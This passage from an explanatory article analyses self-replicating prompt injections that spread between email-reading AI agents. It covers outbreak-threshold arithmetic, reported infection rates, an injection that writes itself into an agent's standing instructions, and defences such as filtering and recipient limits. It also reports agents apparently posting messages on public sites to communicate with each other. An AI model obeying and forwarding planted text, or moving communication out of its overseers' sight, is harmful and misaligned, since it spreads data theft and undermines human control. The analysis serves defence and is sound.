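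OpenAI now includes self-replication among the goals GPT-Red pursues in training, and expects future models to resist it better. Cross adds that outside commentators want companies to limit which agents can write to other systems and what their tools can send out. That advice is worth following even if the training works, because a company may keep using an older model for some time.

### When copying becomes an outbreak

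Whether a message spreads widely depends on how many new copies each copy produces. Suppose that an agent's reply containing a planted instruction reaches 20 people. Of these, 30% have agents that read and answer their mail, and 10% of those agents copy the text into a similar message. On average, each copy then produces

20 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.6 new copies.

The number of new copies grows from round to round only if each copy produces more than one new copy on average. If 10% of the agents copy the text, each copy produces 0.6 new ones. An attacker who starts with 1,000 copies then gets 600 in the next round and 360 in the one after that, and the spread dies out after about 2,500 copies in total. If 20% of the agents copy the text, each copy produces 1.2 new ones. The same 1,000 copies then lead to 1,200 in the next round, 1,440 in the one after that, and about 6,200 in the tenth.

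Near the threshold, whether an outbreak survives depends partly on luck. If each of the 20 recipients has an independent 6% chance of producing a copy, the average is still 1.2 new copies per message, but an outbreak that starts with one copy will die out about two times in three. If it starts with ten copies, the chance that it dies out is about 2%.

A defence that fails often can therefore still prevent an outbreak, which depends on repeated successes, even though it can't reliably prevent theft, which takes only one. Defenders need to stop slightly more than one copy in six to bring 1.2 below the threshold of 1, and stopping a quarter would bring it down to 0.9. Limiting how many people an agent can write to without approval also helps. Halving the 20 recipients would bring 1.2 back to 0.6.

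The people whose agents obey the early copies may still lose data. A filter that stops a quarter of attacks in a test won't necessarily stop a quarter of the copies in an outbreak, because it tends to treat identical copies the same way and may stop all of them or none. A partial reduction has to come from differences between companies, for instance if some use a filter that recognizes the text and others don't. Exact copying also makes the attack easier to block, because once someone identifies the text, mail providers can block it everywhere.

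Papadopoulos and colleagues use a shorter version of the same reasoning. If an infected agent has probability *p* of infecting each agent it meets, the text tends to spread when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others. At 55%, two meetings are enough. At Morris II's rate of one in five, each compromised assistant would have to send more than five messages to others of the same kind. These thresholds are low, but both rates come from set-ups in which the next agent was ready to receive the text, while 70% of recipients in the example above have no such agent.

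The calculation uses averages, so it misses clusters. In a company that gives every employee the same assistant, the 30% becomes 100%, and each internal message would produce 20 × 1 × 0.10 = 2 new copies. The text could then spread quickly inside that company while dying out everywhere else. Growth would slow over time, because colleagues often write to the same people and more of the copies would reach mailboxes that already had one.

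Time is also missing. An assistant that acts only when an employee makes a request passes the text on slowly, which gives the assistant's supplier a chance to respond. An agent that runs on every incoming email could pass it on within minutes. A copy that an assistant stores and repeatedly retrieves can produce new copies for weeks.

### Malware that uses AI

News reports also use "AI worm" for a program that breaks into computers, copies itself onto them and uses a language model to work out a new attack for each target. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes such a program, which the researchers tested in a closed virtual network with a language model they ran locally. They distinguish it from the self-replicating text that targets email assistants. Page (2026) notes in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that not all experts see cause for panic.

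In that case, the attacker uses the language model to attack a computer with a security flaw. A self-replicating injection does not break into computers, because the victims' own assistants send it on with the permissions they already have. Repairing flaws in computers would not stop the injection, nor would restricting an assistant's outgoing mail stop the malware. The two methods can be combined. One text that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested got an agent to run a program, which then wrote the text into the agent's standing instructions.

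### Warnings without an outbreak

In August 2026, the security writer Daniel Miessler argued in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that the first big AI hack could take this form. He expects open models to match GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 by early 2027. He suggests that attackers may already be collecting email addresses, web forms and other places where agents read outside text, but are holding back because too few people have connected agents to their email.

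His argument concerns the 30% in the example, which is the share of people with such agents. If that share doubled and nothing else changed, each copy would produce 1.2 new ones instead of 0.6. But newer models generally resist planted instructions better, and OpenAI now trains its models against this kind specifically. An attacker who waits is assuming that companies will connect agents faster than developers can improve them. That assumption could prove correct, since many companies still use older or cheaper models, but the lack of attacks so far isn't evidence that anyone is waiting for this reason.

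Attempts to make text spread under more realistic conditions have mostly failed. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but their usual methods failed to produce text that spread there. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts weakened the effect. Only the version that included a program had moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts by others but no evidence that any had spread very well.

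Two reports that give the impression that an outbreak has already happened do not document one. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI自曝*, a repost from another site, claims that AI models may have secretly planted self-replicating prompts across the web. Its evidence is OpenAI's September report, which describes simulated tasks and found nothing outside them. Fortune (2026) covers a real event in which agents apparently built by OpenAI posted messages on public websites to communicate with each other. That is a serious loss of control, but it does not involve an outsider's instruction that gets one agent after another to copy it.

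No outbreak has been confirmed. This is stronger evidence against outbreaks than the lack of confirmed thefts is against thefts, because a message that spreads leaves copies in sent folders and inboxes at many organizations, any of which might report it. A large outbreak would be hard to miss, but a small one that died out after a few steps could easily have gone unnoticed, especially inside a single company.

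The warnings are therefore reasonable as a forecast, but there is little evidence that they describe 2026. An outbreak seems most likely to begin inside one company, or among the customers of one popular assistant, where many agents share the same weakness and write to each other often. Mail providers can best detect it early, by checking whether assistants at unrelated companies are writing messages that contain the same text addressed to AI agents.
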